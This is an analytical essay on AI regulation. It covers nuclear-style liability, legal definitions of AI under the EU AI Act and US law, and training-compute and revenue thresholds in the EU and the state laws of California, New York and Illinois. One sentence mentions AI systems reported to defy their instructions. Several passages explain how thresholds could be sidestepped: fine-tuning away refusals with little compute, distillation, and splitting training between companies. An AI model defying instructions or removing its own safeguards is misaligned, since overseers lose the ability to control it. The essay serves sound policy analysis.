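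All of this seems right, but the finding is partly a result of the method. Hatz counted only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and people who think there are no lessons tend not to write such works. The finding also gives little support to the claim that governments should license AI as they license reactors, because even a failed plan can offer lessons.

The works on domestic regulation come closest to that claim, and they mostly recommend particular practices. Some would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, which would place the burden of proof where nuclear law does. Others would have a single outside body oversee a model from development through deployment, or let private auditors check a company's governance while public officials test the most dangerous capabilities. Another proposal would have developers define reportable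 incidents in advance, so that nobody can redefine a near miss after it happens.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, reached a similar position from a much more skeptical starting point. In a 2023 TIME article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf criticized AI leaders for invoking nuclear danger based on hypothetical future systems while showing little interest in what nuclear regulators require of a plant. Khlaaf wants to borrow nuclear engineering practices, including defined hazards, documented evidence and developer responsibility for safety. People can support these practices without believing that AI could end the world. But engineers can't list the ways a system might fail at an unspecified job, so the developer would have to say what the system is for, which is a heavy demand for a general-purpose model.

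Liability law may be the easiest part to copy. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, the operator of an American reactor must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care whether its competitors are careful. The cap subsidizes the industry, because a severe accident could cost many times that amount. But Congress could create a similar pool for frontier AI developers without first deciding how safe a model has to be.

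## What counts as artificial intelligence in law

An insurance pool for AI developers would need a rule about who has to join, and a licensing law would need one about who has to get a license. The obvious way to write such a rule is to apply it to artificial intelligence and define the term, as the European Union and the United States have both done. Their definitions fairly clearly cover large language models, but lawyers still disagree about whether they cover credit scores and chess programs. A lot of money depends on the answer for credit scores.

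### Six requirements for a definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. Legal scholars had already criticized AI definitions for one fault or another, usually without explaining where their criteria came from. Schuett drew up a list from European and American law. A legal definition should be:

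- not over-inclusive, which means it shouldn't cover cases that need no regulation;
- not under-inclusive, which means it shouldn't miss cases that do;
- precise, so that people can tell whether a particular case falls under it;
- understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge;
- practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is normally available;
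- flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Some of these requirements for a legal definition have legal force. In the EU, an over-inclusive definition may breach the principle of proportionality, and a vague one may breach the principle of legal certainty. American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice.

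The definition of special nuclear material by isotope does well on nearly all of these criteria, but definitions of AI do badly. Schuett found that they clearly met only the flexibility criterion, that their understandability and practicability were debatable, and that they failed the rest. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, defined intelligence by "the ability to achieve goals in the world". A program that plays computer games can achieve goals, but nobody needs to regulate it. A self-driving car that can't recognize pedestrians might not count as intelligent because it is failing at its goals, but that is no reason to leave it unregulated. Other definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which experts also can't agree how to define.

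Schuett admits that the ratings are subjective. But even a better drafter would struggle to raise them much, because the broad words that keep a definition flexible also make it vague.

### Why the word is unstable

Artificial intelligence is an aim rather than a substance like plutonium. Marvin Minsky, another founder, described the field in 1969 as an effort to make machines do tasks that "would require intelligence if done by men". A lawyer can't learn from this description how the machine works. In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems by interviewing specialists, such as doctors, and writing down their knowledge as explicit rules. Today's researchers mostly train models on data. The two methods have little in common except what people hope to achieve with them.

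People also tend to stop calling a method AI once it becomes routine. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". So a legal definition based on AI's aim will be vague, and one based on its methods will go out of date.

Schuett proposes deciding which risk the law should reduce and then defining its causes: the technique behind a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. None of these is enough alone. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but the robot is much more likely to injure someone. Schuett therefore suggests combining the criteria. A law might cover facial recognition (a use) by police, but only if the system relies on supervised learning (a technique), in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled.

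This works well when lawmakers know which use worries them, but less well for a system that can do almost anything. Schuett doubts that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggests defining abilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, meaning "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". But this definition is over-inclusive by Schuett's own standards, because it also covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself and a spam filter that retrains on the messages users report.

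### The European AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It resembles product safety law more than nuclear licensing. Companies usually classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them.

A company's obligations depend mainly on what its system is for. The Act bans a few practices. The latest bans include AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). "High-risk" systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or part of their safety equipment, or if its maker intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, including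 policing, hiring and access to credit. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to disclose that they are AI. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), legislators have postponed them to December 2027 and the high-risk rules for products to August 2028.

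None of these rules applies to software that isn't an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements:

1. It is "a machine-based system". Quantum computers qualify, and so would a biological one that could compute.
2. Its makers designed it to run with "varying levels of autonomy".
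3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means learning while in use.
4. It has objectives, which can be "explicit or implicit".
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence "physical or virtual environments".

Most of the conditions in this list exclude very little. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but a system has enough of it if a person types something in and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly, which a pocket calculator arguably does. Adaptiveness isn't required, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. Nearly all software runs on a machine and influences some environment, even if only a virtual one.

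That leaves only the word "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the word is ambiguous. Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model. The European Commission reads it more broadly and emphasizes the building stage, in which the system derives its way of producing outputs from data or encoded knowledge. The Act's explanatory text excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But it counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and the Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which ran on knowledge that programmers had taken from doctors. A company whose software consists of rules written by experts could therefore use the text to argue either that its software is AI or that it is not.

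The wording closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Its members approved a revised definition in November 2023 to keep the organisation's 2019 AI principles relevant and technically sound, according to OECD (2024). The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, as properties that vary between systems. European legislators moved them into the definition itself, where they look like criteria a system must meet to count as AI.

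### Credit scores

Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. A very simple credit score might work like this:

z = −3 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of credit limit in use)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant who has missed two payments and used half of the credit limit, z is −0.2 and the probability of default is about 45 percent. A computer, not anyone at the bank, found the numbers −3, 0.9 and 2 by fitting the formula to the records of past borrowers, which is learning from data in a fairly plain sense. Mathematically, the formula is also the smallest possible neural network, with a single artificial neuron.

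Lenders did not want the AI Act to cover logistic regression. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) explains that credit scores come mostly from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, and urges officials not to disrupt them. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's lobby, says it helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation.

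In the final guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It concedes that they can infer, but only in a narrow way that doesn't go beyond "basic data processing". The exclusion is badly worded, because read literally it might cover only tools that speed up a regression, and not a credit-scoring model that is itself a regression. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on an earlier version, says only that such methods "could" be out of scope, and finds no obvious logic behind the Commission's examples. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, points out that the Commission excludes systems for improving optimization, yet its own example of an AI system's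 objective is optimizing a cost function.

Leaseurope argues that logistic regression is deterministic, easy to interpret and fixed after deployment. These are good reasons to worry less about it, but not to exclude it from the definition of AI. Many neural networks are also fixed after deployment, and the definition doesn't require a system to be adaptive or hard to interpret.

The Commission also suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it in an established way for many years. This would nearly write into law what McCarthy complained about, that people stop calling a system AI once it works. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so by 2037 it will have been in use for twenty years. Regulators are unlikely to exempt language models because of their age, so age can't be what distinguishes a credit score from AI.

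### Chess programs and agents

A traditional chess program uses a method called minimax: it looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula that programmers wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked roughly this way, and most people would have called it AI. The European Commission gives a minimax chess program as an example of a system outside the definition, because it does not learn from data. But a few pages earlier, it lists "search and optimisation methods", which include minimax, among the logic-based techniques that count as AI.

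Stockfish, the leading free chess program, scored positions with hand-written formulas until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. In the Commission's view, that update turned Stockfish into an AI system, although it made the program better at chess without making it more dangerous.

Lawyers have little trouble deciding whether the definition covers an AI agent. The European Commission notes on its AI Act help pages that the law does not define "AI agent" but that the existing definitions cover agents. Deciding where the system begins and ends is harder. Suppose a lender uses ordinary software to collect bank statements, a language model to summarize them, a logistic regression to produce a score and a second language model to draft the decision. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if together they materially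 influence a decision about a person, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a system up. The NRC similarly adds up the plutonium at neighboring sites. A lender whose score was outside the Act on its own could therefore probably bring the whole process under the Act by adding a language model to summarize the applicant's file.

### American definitions and the results

Congress enacted its main definition of AI in January 2021, in a law to coordinate AI research. The definition, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), largely repeats the OECD's older wording from 2019. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It also describes such systems as perceiving an environment, turning their perceptions into models by automated analysis,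 and using the models to formulate options.

The list of outputs does not include "content", but a language model still qualifies because it can make recommendations. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is more awkward now that developers have reported AI systems defying their instructions. A company might argue that a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it is not legally AI. That argument would probably fail, because the definition only requires that a system "can" work towards human-defined objectives. The OECD's members dropped the phrase in 2023, but the 2024 edition of the Code still has it.

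Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces an older federal definition with five alternatives. One is any artificial system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which arguably includes a thermostat.

The table applies each definition to the same five cases. The results are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings, and reasonable readers could disagree with several of them.

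| Case | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, text alone | AI Act, Commission's reading | Federal definition of 2021 | Defense act for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula that adds up sales | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Logistic-regression credit score | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Minimax chess program | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably | Probably |
| Language model | Yes | Yes, once it has an interface | Yes, once it has an interface | Yes | Yes |
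| Agent made of several models and ordinary software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The interface matters because the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component and regulates general-purpose models separately. The spreadsheet is an easy case only because its formula does addition. If the shopkeeper switches to the forecasting function, which fits a straight line through past sales and extends it, the spreadsheet performs linear regression and raises the same question as the credit score.

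### Rules written for predictive AI

A credit score and a chatbot may both be AI, but a rule that suits one can be useless for the other. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) identify four differences between the two types of AI. They argue that lawmakers spent a decade designing rules for predictive AI, trained for one specific task, and now apply those rules to generative AI, trained on broad data without a specific task in mind.

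Predictive systems mostly help institutions make decisions about people, so the same principles (notice, explanation, nondiscrimination) make sense for hiring, lending and housing. Generative models are general and easy to adapt. One language model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A rule that covers all of them has to rely on technical properties such as the model's size, and ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

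Language models are also harder to evaluate. A lender can test a model that predicts loan outcomes by holding back 10,000 old loans from training and counting how often the model is correct. A language model has no single task to check, so evaluators test general abilities, which are often a poor guide to how it will perform at a particular job. Fine-tuning the model afterward can also change the results.

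The legal issues also differ. Generative AI raises questions about copyright, defamation and help with weapons, each of which has its own body of law and experts.

Finally, responsibility is harder to assign for generative AI than for predictive systems. The developer of a predictive system often works with the customer and knows what the system is for. With generative AI, one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. Courts can apply American product liability law to a faulty component if they can tell it apart from the finished product, but adapting a model changes the component.

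Wang and Barocas conclude that regulators should usually target uses and consequences, because companies can engineer their way around a technical definition. For example, the television company Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna so that its service would not legally count as a public broadcast. The case went to the Supreme Court, which ruled that the service worked like a cable company and infringed copyright. Wang and Barocas still accept technical definitions as a last resort, if rules based on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They give nuclear safety as an example of a field that needs such definitions, and they think the risk of catastrophe from generative AI may justify them too. Their critique of technical definitions is therefore strongest against general AI laws and rather weak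 against a narrow law about catastrophic risk.

### How much the vagueness matters

Courts cope with vague terms in many laws, but Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most and that leaving it to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. American nuclear law offers some support for leaving a term undefined, since "adequate protection" has survived for decades without a definition. But that phrase concerns how safe a reactor must be, and every reactor owner knows that the law applies. A software company that isn't sure whether its product is AI may not know that it has a regulator to ask. In Europe, only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and litigation is slow.

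A better reply is that a broad definition does little harm if the duties attach to narrower categories. Schuett, revising the paper after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, called the term AI in that draft an "empty shell", because the real content was in a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. Legislators later dropped the list of techniques, which left the general definition with more work to do, but they kept the list of uses. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. (There is a small exception. Companies that provide or use any AI system have a duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduced to taking supportive measures.)

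This argument supports broad definitions and counts against narrow ones. Classifying a spam filter as AI adds almost nothing to its maker's compliance costs. But software that falls outside the definition can't be high-risk or prohibited under the Act, whatever it does to people. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract. Many scores are produced by logistic regression. If that method isn't AI, those scores fall outside the high-risk category, and an applicant's protection under the Act depends on which method the bank used.

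Lenders had a practical reason to dispute the definition of AI. Companies can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it does only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if it profiles people, as a credit score does. Legislators could have exempted simple statistical methods from the credit category alone. Excluding those methods from the definition of AI also removes them from the rules on hiring, welfare benefits and policing.

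The narrower categories also have unclear boundaries. In 2026 legislators did not change Article 3(1), but they rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which they said lacked "the necessary clarity". The European Commission's draft treats a mortgage as an essential service but not a holiday loan, so a system that scores people only for holiday loans is not high-risk.

General-purpose systems are the hardest to fit into a list of uses. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything is deemed to intend the high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A company selling an all-purpose assistant would have to meet the high-risk requirements or explain clearly, in all its materials, what the assistant is not for.

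## Training compute and company size as legal stand-ins for danger

Regulating AI by listing its uses works better for credit scoring than for a general-purpose model, so legislators worried about catastrophic harm have looked for something they can measure in the model itself. They have mostly chosen training compute. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶. The operation count is a proxy for danger, and it is useful only as far as it tracks what a model can do. The three states also use the developer's revenue as a proxy when deciding which companies get the heavier duties.

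### Why lawmakers count operations

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, directs a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training begins. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well. Capability tests do worse because they can't be run before the model is trained.

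A developer can estimate training compute on paper using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes when the model processes a token, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the weights.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

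That is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

An outsider can also calculate the training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of full speed. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ over a 52-day training run. If the company reported only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a regulator who knew the size of the data center and the dates of the run could tell that the figure was too low by a factor of about seven.

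The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, because the rest add no arithmetic. This matters for many recent models, which send each token through only part of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula correctly gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ with 37 billion parameters, well below the European line, but counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

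An easily measured number is useful only if it is related to ability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that language models improved predictably with more compute. Across many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss, a measure of error in predicting text, by about 11 percent. Models that predicted text better also turned out to be better at most other things, so legislators had a number that rose with general ability and that they could know in advance. Wang and Barocas are mostly critical of such proxies but agree that these let regulators intervene before anyone has built or released a dangerous system.

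### What the thresholds do

| Law | Compute threshold | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
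| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents |

The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The American laws allow no exceptions above or below their threshold, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

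The training-compute threshold in U.S. state AI laws predates those laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has crossed the compute threshold and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

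New York's legislators originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a cost test, covering models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The definitions in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word. The act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

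New York's law also has the provision that most resembles a nuclear license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay a share of the supervising office's costs. But the statement covers only things like names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The company doesn't have to show that its model is safe or get the office to approve the model.

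Illinois followed California and New York when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike the other two states' laws, SB 315 requires an independent audit of every large frontier developer each year. In the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditors report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but they aren't asked to decide whether that framework is good enough.

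Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, and Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the convergence more important than the differences. Convergence makes compliance easier for companies, which can apply one definition in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so companies have little choice about complying. The drawback of convergence is that if 10²⁶ is a bad threshold, all three states have now adopted it.

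### How the number dates

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, an equal model will fall below the threshold after

h × log₂(compute today ÷ threshold) months.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Matching the model in the example with less than 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.85 halvings (log₂ 3.6), or about 15 months at that rate.

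A newer estimate, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), is slower. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44, or five and a half halvings in 72 months. At that rate of one halving every 13 months, the European threshold in the example would last about two years.

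The thirteen-month estimate is probably somewhat slow. Patel and Han used published methods, while the leading companies keep their best ones secret, and their training runs used about a millionth of the compute of a run at the European threshold. They also looked only at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Either rate is fast compared with legislation. Companies had more than two years to prepare for parts of the AI Act after it came into force, which is longer than the threshold lasts in the example.

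Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek's V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, with about a sixth of the training compute. A regulator who set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023 to identify models at least as capable as GPT-4 would therefore have missed V3.

The most recent evidence on the pace of progress comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published how well its models predicted text after pretraining. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyzes the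 results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. With natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

A company can lower its loss by using better methods or more compute, and a graph of loss against release date doesn't show how much each contributed. We therefore can't conclude from the graph that compute thresholds now become outdated seven times faster too. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, its new models are further above the thresholds than its old ones, and the laws work as intended. If it mostly found better methods, a competitor that learns them may soon match those models with less compute than the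 thresholds specify.

A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration is partly a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and added a lot of compute. This is a reasonable default explanation, although gw admits that it may be wrong.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad as chips improve and more companies can afford to cross it. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Two hundred models can't all be at the frontier, so by then the threshold could cover many unremarkable models while still missing a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

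### What the count leaves out

The six-times formula covers pretraining. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program rewards successful attempts. The legal compute thresholds include this stage, though people often say they don't. All three states expressly count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, and the European threshold is also cumulative.

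These laws give every operation the same weight, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities much more than one spent on pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o got a capability score of 127 and o3 got 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

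That reasoning takes compute as well, but none of it counts towards a training threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example writes a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it uses

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The training run took 45 million times as much computation as a single answer. A user can therefore run the model a thousand times longer on a hard problem, which may let it solve one it would otherwise have failed, and still use only a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

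Training compute also fails to account for tools. A model that can search the web, run code and correct its mistakes can do things that the same model can't do by writing text alone, and adding the tools takes no training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some indirect evidence that this matters. It describes an acceleration at about the time companies scaled up reinforcement learning and reasoning, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models in that test had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

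Distillation is probably the hardest gap to close. A developer has a large model produce examples and trains a smaller one to imitate them. Suppose the small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens of the large model's output. Training takes 9 × 10²³ operations. The AI Act's explanatory text also counts the generation of synthetic data, which here takes

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

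The total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold, even though the small model may have gained much of the large model's ability.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed, in December 2025, also covered smaller models with capabilities similar to those of large ones if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The replacement text matches California's law and is simpler, but it lacks this clause, which was the only part written for such models.

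Very specialized models can also fall outside the state laws, which cover only "foundation models" with broad training data and general abilities. This limit addresses a common complaint, repeated by Wang and Barocas, that a compute threshold would cover harmless climate models. But it also excludes a model that works only with DNA. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released one called Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion letters of genetic sequence in its training data. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for its training compute, more than twenty times the biological threshold in Biden's executive order. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, a precaution that none of the three state laws would have required.

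### Measuring the result of training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures partly to propose a different proxy. Developers would agree on perplexity limits, and none would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. This addresses the main weakness of a compute threshold, because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the resources used. The limit would still apply to a developer that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute.

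Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and considers loss an excellent research tool, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The legal count of operations is better in this respect because it at least includes that stage. Lorica, summarizing Anthropic's argument, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

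Perplexity would also be awkward to use in law. As Mowshowitz notes, scores depend on the test data and on how each developer divides text into tokens, so figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. A government would have to choose a common text, correct for differences in tokenization and keep the text out of everyone's training data. It could get a firm score only after pretraining, though developers can forecast one. This seems manageable for a voluntary agreement among a few laboratories that trust each other's engineers, but a law based on perplexity seems less likely to survive a lawsuit.

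### Models that somebody else has changed

A law that counts training compute also has to specify whose compute it is. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it changes the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

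In the running example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who wanted to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests might fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, which takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is 1/500,000 of the computing needed for the rule to apply. The rule makes sense for finding companies that have built a more capable model, and it exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But it is almost useless for finding people who have made a model more dangerous by removing its safeguards, because that takes so little computing.

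California's law may also miss a model whose training is split between two companies. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model is arguably a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10²⁶ itself, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to report anything. A court might well reject that reading, since the law says to include the original training run in the count. New York copied this wording.

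### Regulating the company

Since dangerous models are so hard to identify by size, lawmakers could instead regulate the companies likely to build them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that many of the risks depend on how well a developer protects its research, what it does with unreleased models and how it makes decisions about safety, rather than on any one model. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, without licensing every loan or policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies whose spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

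Regulating by company size has an advantage when training methods change, because a company that moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from one huge model to fifty small ones, still has the same total budget. The law can also cover models that the company never releases, and it exempts startups and universities, which matters a lot to legislators. One stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

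Compute thresholds were partly a test of wealth from the start. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of full speed, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the final training run alone would cost almost $140 million. But the price of an operation keeps falling, so the threshold becomes a weaker test of wealth over time, a problem that a threshold in dollars avoids.

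Revenue is an odd measure to use, though, because the danger comes from what a company builds, which may have little to do with how much it sells. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would have to publish California's short report and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in February doesn't count as large until the following January.

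A spending test would cover such a company immediately, and the first version of New York's bill had one. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes that version as applying to laboratories that spend at least $100 million on training. Accountants have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research, whereas companies already report revenue and auditors already check it. This weakness in a spending test is probably acceptable if the aim is to find companies that could build something dangerous.

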